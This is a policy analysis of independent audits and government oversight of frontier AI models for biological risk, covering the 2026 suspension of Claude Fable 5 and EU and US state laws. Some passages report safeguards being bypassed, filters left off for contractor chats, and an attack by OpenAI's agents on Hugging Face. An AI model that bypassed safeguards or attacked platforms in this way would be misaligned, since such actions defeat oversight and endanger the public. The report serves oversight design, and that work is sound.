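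Access conditions fail if someone gets past the filters, borrows an approved account or has valid credentials but intends harm. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Overly strict conditions mostly harm legitimate researchers who struggle to prove who they are, such as students or people at small laboratories. SecureBio wants a national standard to replace each company's own rules, with advanced biological abilities closed to unverified users by default.

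A **veto** would let a government block a release based on an audit. Only a veto can stop a developer determined to go ahead, though the developer might still launch in another country, keep using the model internally or present a new model as a minor update. If officials block a harmless model, the developer loses revenue and scientists lose a useful tool. If they approve a dangerous one, people may trust it more than they would have without the approval. Officials also tend to get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a medicine they delayed, which could make them too cautious, although political pressure could push them the other way.

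The auditor should probably not have the power to veto a release. A developer already has reasons to pressure an auditor whose report might embarrass it, and would have many more if the auditor could block the release.

### Liability protection

Under SecureBio's proposal, a developer that submitted its models for independent testing and addressed the risks the testers identified would get some protection from lawsuits if a model later contributed to harm.

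The proposal would correct a perverse incentive not to test. A developer that tests its model creates a record of what it knew, which a victim's lawyers could use in court. Protection could make testing the safer legal choice as well as the more responsible one.

How well this legal protection works depends on what counts as addressing a risk. If a developer could qualify by making token changes, victims would lose their claims and get little safety in return. A careful law would limit the protection to the version the auditor tested and to claims over the kind of harm the audit covered. It would also withdraw protection from a developer that had misled the auditor or later weakened its safeguards.

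The incentive is also weaker for the worst outcomes, because a developer can lose no more than its assets, however many people a pandemic harms. Liability protection could make an audit more attractive to a developer, but it would not replace the power to block a dangerous release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government used something close to a veto, though it had no procedure for one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

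The cause was a software security concern unrelated to biology. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Tech Policy Press calls what followed inside the administration a "frenzied process". SecureBio says the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. It ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

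The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* also reports, and Fable returned the next day.

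Accounts of what changed in between are less complete. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that neither side had detailed any technical changes. On June 30, Anthropic described a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It also said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's results do not explain why the government needed to suspend the model.

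Nearly every step of the decision was improvised. A report that another company sent privately triggered it, and the government had published no threshold for the report to meet. The Commerce Department then used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, to deal with a fault that an American could have exploited just as easily. Nobody had said in advance what Anthropic would have to fix or who would check the repair. According to SecureBio, the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

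The government's one reasonable argument was that, if the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a long procedure would have left the model exposed while they debated. But a procedure can include emergency powers. For example, a law could let officials suspend a model for a few days if they gave the developer written reasons and arranged an independent test before extending the suspension. Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

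The episode also affected other launches. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

A similar dispute about biology would be harder to settle. Anthropic could check a claim about software by running the same task on other models, but the two sides might need months of experiments to find out whether a chatbot's laboratory advice would help an attacker. The government would have to decide long before the results came in.

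### One finding, two kinds of release

The choice between the five methods depends heavily on whether the developer keeps control of the model. In a hypothetical audit two weeks before launch, a model outscores every expert on a virology test, and a helpful-only version of it completes most of the agentic tasks. The launch version refuses only 60% of the requests it should refuse, so the auditor recommends delaying the launch until it refuses at least 90%.

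| Method | Model served online | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The developer may retrain the refusals before launch, or launch on time and repair them later | Better refusals would barely help, so the useful advice is to withhold the model |
| Publication | Public pressure may speed up a repair, though attackers learn of the weakness too | A report before release may persuade the developer to wait; afterwards it can only warn others |
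| Comply or explain | The developer might argue that its filters catch what the refusals miss, which the auditor can test | The developer has to justify releasing the ability itself, perhaps because similar models are already free |
| Conditions | The public gets the model with biology requests blocked, and verified scientists get more | Vetted users could get the model first, but one leaked copy would end the restriction |
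| Veto | The launch waits until the model passes a retest, perhaps a few weeks later | The veto works if it comes before release, and is useless afterwards |

For the online model, conditions are probably the best response. The developer can launch on time with biology requests blocked, repair the refusals and then ask the auditor to retest the model before relaxing the block. A duty to comply or explain would also help, because the developer would have to say publicly if it decided to relax the block without a retest. A veto would be worth keeping for a developer that refused to do either.

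None of this works for the open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals. So the decision depends on what the model can do, including after someone retrains it.

Mistakes also last longer when a developer cannot withdraw a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, argues that the risk from misuse is relatively low for models that a company can withdraw, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse. This is less reassuring for biology than for hacking, since the first sign of misuse could be an outbreak, but withdrawing the model can still limit the damage.

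Suppose a dangerous model adds a 0.1% chance of a serious attack each month. If the developer notices the danger and withdraws the model after three months, the total added risk is about 0.3%. If the model is open-weight and people can use it for five years, the total is about 5.8% (1 − 0.999^60), or nearly twenty times as much. But if someone else released an equally capable open model after one year, the first model would add little risk from then on, and its total would be about 1.2%.

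Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. If it wrongly withholds the weights, it can still publish them later, with some delay to researchers who need to run or modify their own copy. An auditor should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before clearing a model for open-weight release than before clearing the same model for online use. The developer could also offer the model online first, with safeguards, and use what it learns to decide whether to release the weights.

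### Biological models

Many academic groups that build biological AI models could not afford a full audit, and testing every model would burden a lot of harmless research. In a 2024 *Science* article, *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that governments require tests only of high-risk biological models, such as those trained with very large amounts of computing power or on especially sensitive biological data. They argued that developers' voluntary commitments were valuable but not enough.

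The proposal would exempt the many small tools that do one narrow job. It would also give developers a trigger they could apply before training, while they can still plan for a test or leave out the sensitive data.

The weakness of a rule based on computing power and training data is that both are only proxies for danger. Evo, for example, was too small for President Biden's executive order to cover. The data criterion could cover a small model like Evo, but only if somebody keeps an up-to-date list of sensitive data. Another group could also retrain an exempt model on such data, so the rule would have to apply to modified models as well as new ones.

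Even a well-chosen trigger doesn't determine what should happen after a bad result. Refusals and account checks do little for a model that its authors intend to publish. The realistic options are to publish it, to let approved scientists use it on a controlled server, or to withhold it. Academic groups have little experience running a secure service, so a public body might have to host the few models that need one.

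### When to test again

Developers keep changing their models and safeguards after release. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's biology filters so that they switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, it reported about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. If the two figures were comparable and nothing else had changed, the filters would trigger about 9% as often as they did at first (0.15 × 0.6).

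The August change did not necessarily reduce safety. Anthropic says it mainly helped people with everyday health and educational questions, and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. Outside testers could check this quickly using both harmless and dangerous requests. Each adjustment might seem too small to justify a retest, so a sensible rule would base that decision on the total change since the last audit.

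The auditor need not repeat the whole audit each time something changes or a problem is found. A change to the filters calls for a new safeguard test, while extra training or new tools could also affect the model's abilities. If researchers find a way past the safeguards, the auditor should check whether the repair works and whether it blocks useful requests. When misuse is discovered, as with the scientists Anthropic blocked, the auditor can test whether the model gives similar help to others. If a test turns out to be flawed, the auditor may only need to re-examine old results.

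Other changes affect the standard rather than the model. An old score may lead to a different conclusion if a developer revises a threshold, or if new evidence shows that people can turn a model's advice into laboratory work. A finding could also expire after a fixed period, so that somebody has to review it even if nothing obvious has changed.

All of these triggers depend on someone noticing the change. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on exchanges with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. The company disclosed the lapse in its August risk report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. An auditor who tested only the public product would have found the filters working throughout. To catch a lapse like this, an auditor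 would need a list of every place where people can use the model and a way to check that the safeguards are on in each.

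## What laws and agreements now require

No American law yet requires an outsider to test whether an AI model could help with a biological attack. The European Union comes closest to requiring this, with a binding law and a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but those auditors will check whether a company has followed its own safety plan.

### Compliance audits and capability tests

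A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law or its own plan requires, while a capability test measures what a model can do. Suppose a developer's plan requires a virology test for every new model and added safeguards for any model that scores above 50%. A model scores 45%, so the developer releases it without the added safeguards. A compliance auditor confirms that the developer tested the right version and followed its rule. An outside tester with better prompts might get 60% from the same model, but the auditor's report would still be accurate.

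Each method can also catch problems that the other misses. A compliance auditor reading Anthropic's records could have found that contractors' exchanges had no filters for 11 months, while SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found that its refusals had weakened.

The table compares the main laws and agreements as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out Virginia, which is only studying the use of independent verification organisations. It also leaves out the companies' pledges to host embedded evaluators, which are discussed later in this section.

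| Instrument | Who is covered | Must an outsider be involved? | Is biological risk named? | Must testing precede release? | Can the result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Not routinely, but the Commission can appoint experts | Yes, in the preamble | Yes, by the developer | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
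| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, for a capability test, with two exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of very large models with revenue over $500 million | Yes, for a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Yes | The developer must summarise its risk assessments by release | No, but the state can seek fines |
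| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | As in Illinois | No, but the developer must disclose how far it used one | Yes | As in Illinois | No, but the states can seek fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No | Not in SB 813 | No | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Yes, to audit the company's controls | Yes | No set test | No |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Yes, the government | The order focuses on cybersecurity | The government asks for a month's access | No |
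| CAISI testing agreements | Developers that sign | Yes, government testers run capability tests | CAISI has tested for it | Often, but not always | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. The Act itself does not require them to use outside testers.

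The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is optional, but gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that does not sign has to show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers biology.

That chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among four risks that every signatory must assess. Both the developer's staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model for capabilities that pose these risks. The code allows evaluators deep access, including to helpful-only versions of the model, but how much access is "appropriate" depends on the case, which leaves room for dispute. For most tests, the code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time.

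A developer can forgo outside evaluators in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks. This condition is weaker when the earlier model's score was already near-perfect, because a more capable model may score the same. The second is when the developer searched early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Developers might use this exception often because there are so few specialists in biology.

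Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict or withdraw a model or order its recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer can launch a model without waiting for approval, so these powers do not amount to a licence. The Commission also does not yet have all the tools it needs to use them in biology, because the consortium building its biological tests has three years to finish them.

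### Illinois

Of the three American states with laws on the most advanced models, only Illinois requires outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

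From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model may have crossed one, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, if that help could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage.

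Once a year, an independent auditor must check whether the company has substantially complied. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act and any other material the audit reasonably requires. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail.

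This is an audit in the full sense, but the criteria come largely from the company's own plan. If the company commits in its plan to an outside biological test before every release, the auditor has to check that the test took place. Committing to outside tests only when the company sees fit would apparently also satisfy the Act, but would leave the auditor little to check. The company can also change its plan, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In principle, it could lower a standard, release a model and publish the justification afterwards.

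The Act excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another foundation model. This resembles the idea of uplift, but it is unclear how the exclusion applies to a model that pieces together scattered facts or diagnoses a failed experiment. Companies and auditors are therefore likely to disagree about such cases.

The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger public safety or national security, and those redactions can also apply to the copy that state officials see. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to see some unredacted reports. If officials see only redacted copies, only the company and its auditor can check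 the redactions.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Davis Wright Tremaine puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates of audit costs. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines.

Nobody has carried out an audit under the Act yet. Its first deadline is January 1, 2027, when large developers must have filed a statement identifying themselves and their owners.

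### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws have the same requirements for safety plans and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but neither law requires it to use any.

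New York briefly had a stronger law. The version enacted in December 2025 prohibited the release of models that posed risks of critical harm, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The legislature then repealed that text. Its replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own plan, but gives the state no power to block a model's release. A company that had promised not to release a model above some biological threshold without safeguards would risk a fine of up to $1 million if it released one anyway.

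Two more California laws, signed in September 2026, deal with auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The agency will also write procedures for suspending designated organizations, for example over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

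Neither licensed verifiers nor a registry creates demand for audits. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire a verifier, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. The bill's one modest incentive is that if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. SecureBio's proposal for liability protection would give developers a much stronger incentive.

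SB 813 could still be useful for biology. Verifiers must have expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems but need not audit compliance with state law, so a specialist in biological capability tests could apply. The bill's usefulness depends largely on how the agency treats payment. Verifiers may charge market rates, but testing a leading model also takes a great deal of computing, and a rule that covered only fees would not address dependence on developers for that computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, on the site of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, gives an example from METR's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and ran a model from the same family as the attackers.

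### The White House accord and other promises

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for biosecurity and other risks, and an internal team will make sure the monitoring works. An independent external auditor will assess both, and a committee of the board will oversee everyone involved.

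The auditor's task is closer to a compliance audit than a capability test. An auditor could fulfil it by checking that the company's biological filters and alarms work, without measuring what the model can do when they are off. The accord is voluntary, and its only reference to legislation is that legislation may make sense "over time". The accord is less specific about testing before release than the promises leading companies made to the White House in 2023.

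After the companies that signed the accord met administration officials on December 3, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor by December 31. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to apply.

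Setting those standards could also create antitrust risk. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on them, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Rivals who agreed on a biological test and held back any model that failed it might face the same accusation. A law requiring the test would reduce that risk.

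President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a separate system of voluntary government reviews. The government asks for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, Fortune (2026) reported. The order focuses on cybersecurity, and the framework for the reviews is confidential. Advocates asked the president to publish the framework in September, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). While it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers test for biological risk, or what result would worry them.

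CAISI's testing agreements do provide for capability tests, but they bind only the companies that sign them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Dario Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic in September 2026, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. These evaluators could test a model's biological abilities at each checkpoint instead of in the last days before launch, and notice if filters were off in an internal system. How much the public learns will depend on who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

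### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a federal AI law. The main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July 2026 and would set national standards for independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements. This could block Illinois's requirement before any audits have been carried out under it.

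Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the federal bill to override state AI laws, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In June, the two had drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Even though Democrats will control both houses from January, two of the three speakers at a December debate doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

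Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would come closer to requiring biological testing. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their most advanced models and have them independently evaluated. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department, and no other agency, could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

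The draft would avoid much of the improvisation behind the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but its standard would be hard to meet for biological risks. A judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator can show that a model outscores virologists or that its safeguards fail, but would struggle to prove from this that a biological attack was imminent. Attackers might need months of laboratory work, and by the time an attack was imminent, suspending the model might achieve little. A standard based on the model's abilities and the state of its safeguards would better suit the available evidence.

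Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal would override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the proposal is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law.

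### Should biological tests be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory tests can point out that a developer can easily leave a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, and the institute could do nothing about it. Compliance audits do not solve this problem, because they check only whether a company has kept its promises. A law that requires only compliance audits may even discourage ambitious safety plans, since a company that promises less can pass its audit more easily. If every leading developer had to take the same biological test, none would gain an advantage by promising less.

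Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued at the December debate that legislators first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested turning to established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Setting a standard is difficult in biology because experts cannot agree on what score would make a model too dangerous to release. A test written into a statute would also go out of date quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test's comparison with experts is already out of date for the best models.

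A law can require a test without setting a passing score. It could require every developer above a certain size to give qualified testers a helpful-only version of each new model, and let a technical body choose and update the tests. The government would receive the full results, and the public would receive a redacted version. Schruers's objection would then apply only to a further rule that blocked any model scoring above a fixed level, and the evidence is not yet good enough to support such a rule.

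Compulsory testing has drawbacks even if models don't have to meet a pass mark. More people would handle helpful-only models and hazardous results. There are too few specialists to test every large model thoroughly, so a law that took effect immediately would lead to long queues or poor tests. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, and a testing law could start with the few models closest to a dangerous threshold. A government could also use compulsory access to pressure a company it disliked, which is a reason to let courts review its decisions.

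Another objection is that states might set different requirements. Schruers warned that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses, though the $500 million revenue threshold would spare most of them from audits like those in Illinois. For biology, a greater concern is that repeating similar tests for several states would take up specialists' time and expose secret test questions more often. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes a broad federal override of state laws but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. A biological attack is plainly such a risk. One national test that states agreed to accept would be better than several state tests.

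Fiefia said the public seems to strongly support mandatory audits. He said Utah's legislators are more concerned about how to introduce them without enlarging the government and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. The White House opposed Fiefia's AI bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, and the bill did not pass the Utah Senate.

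### Foreign and open-weight developers

AI laws can apply to developers based outside the jurisdiction that passed them. A Chinese developer that puts a model on the European market has the same duties there as an American one. New York's law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and Illinois requires large developers that do any of these things there to file a disclosure statement. Developers cannot avoid these laws by publishing a model's weights. Illinois and New York both define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those that pose systemic risk.

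The thresholds leave larger gaps. A laboratory with revenue below $500 million is exempt from the Illinois audit however capable its model, and a developer that gives its model away may earn too little to reach that threshold. Most biological AI models fall outside all three state laws, which cover only models designed for general use and trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a specialised protein-design tool meets neither condition.

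Enforcement is harder still. A foreign company with no staff or assets in Illinois could ignore a fine. The Commission could order it to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market, and large hosting sites would probably comply, but attackers could still use existing copies.

This objection applies less to testing than to blocking releases, because a government needs no legal power to test an open-weight model once it is public. It can download the model, as RAND did with several, and remove the safeguards itself. Compulsory access is useful mainly before release, when a bad result could still keep the weights private. Compelling a foreign developer to give that access would require the cooperation of the developer's own government.
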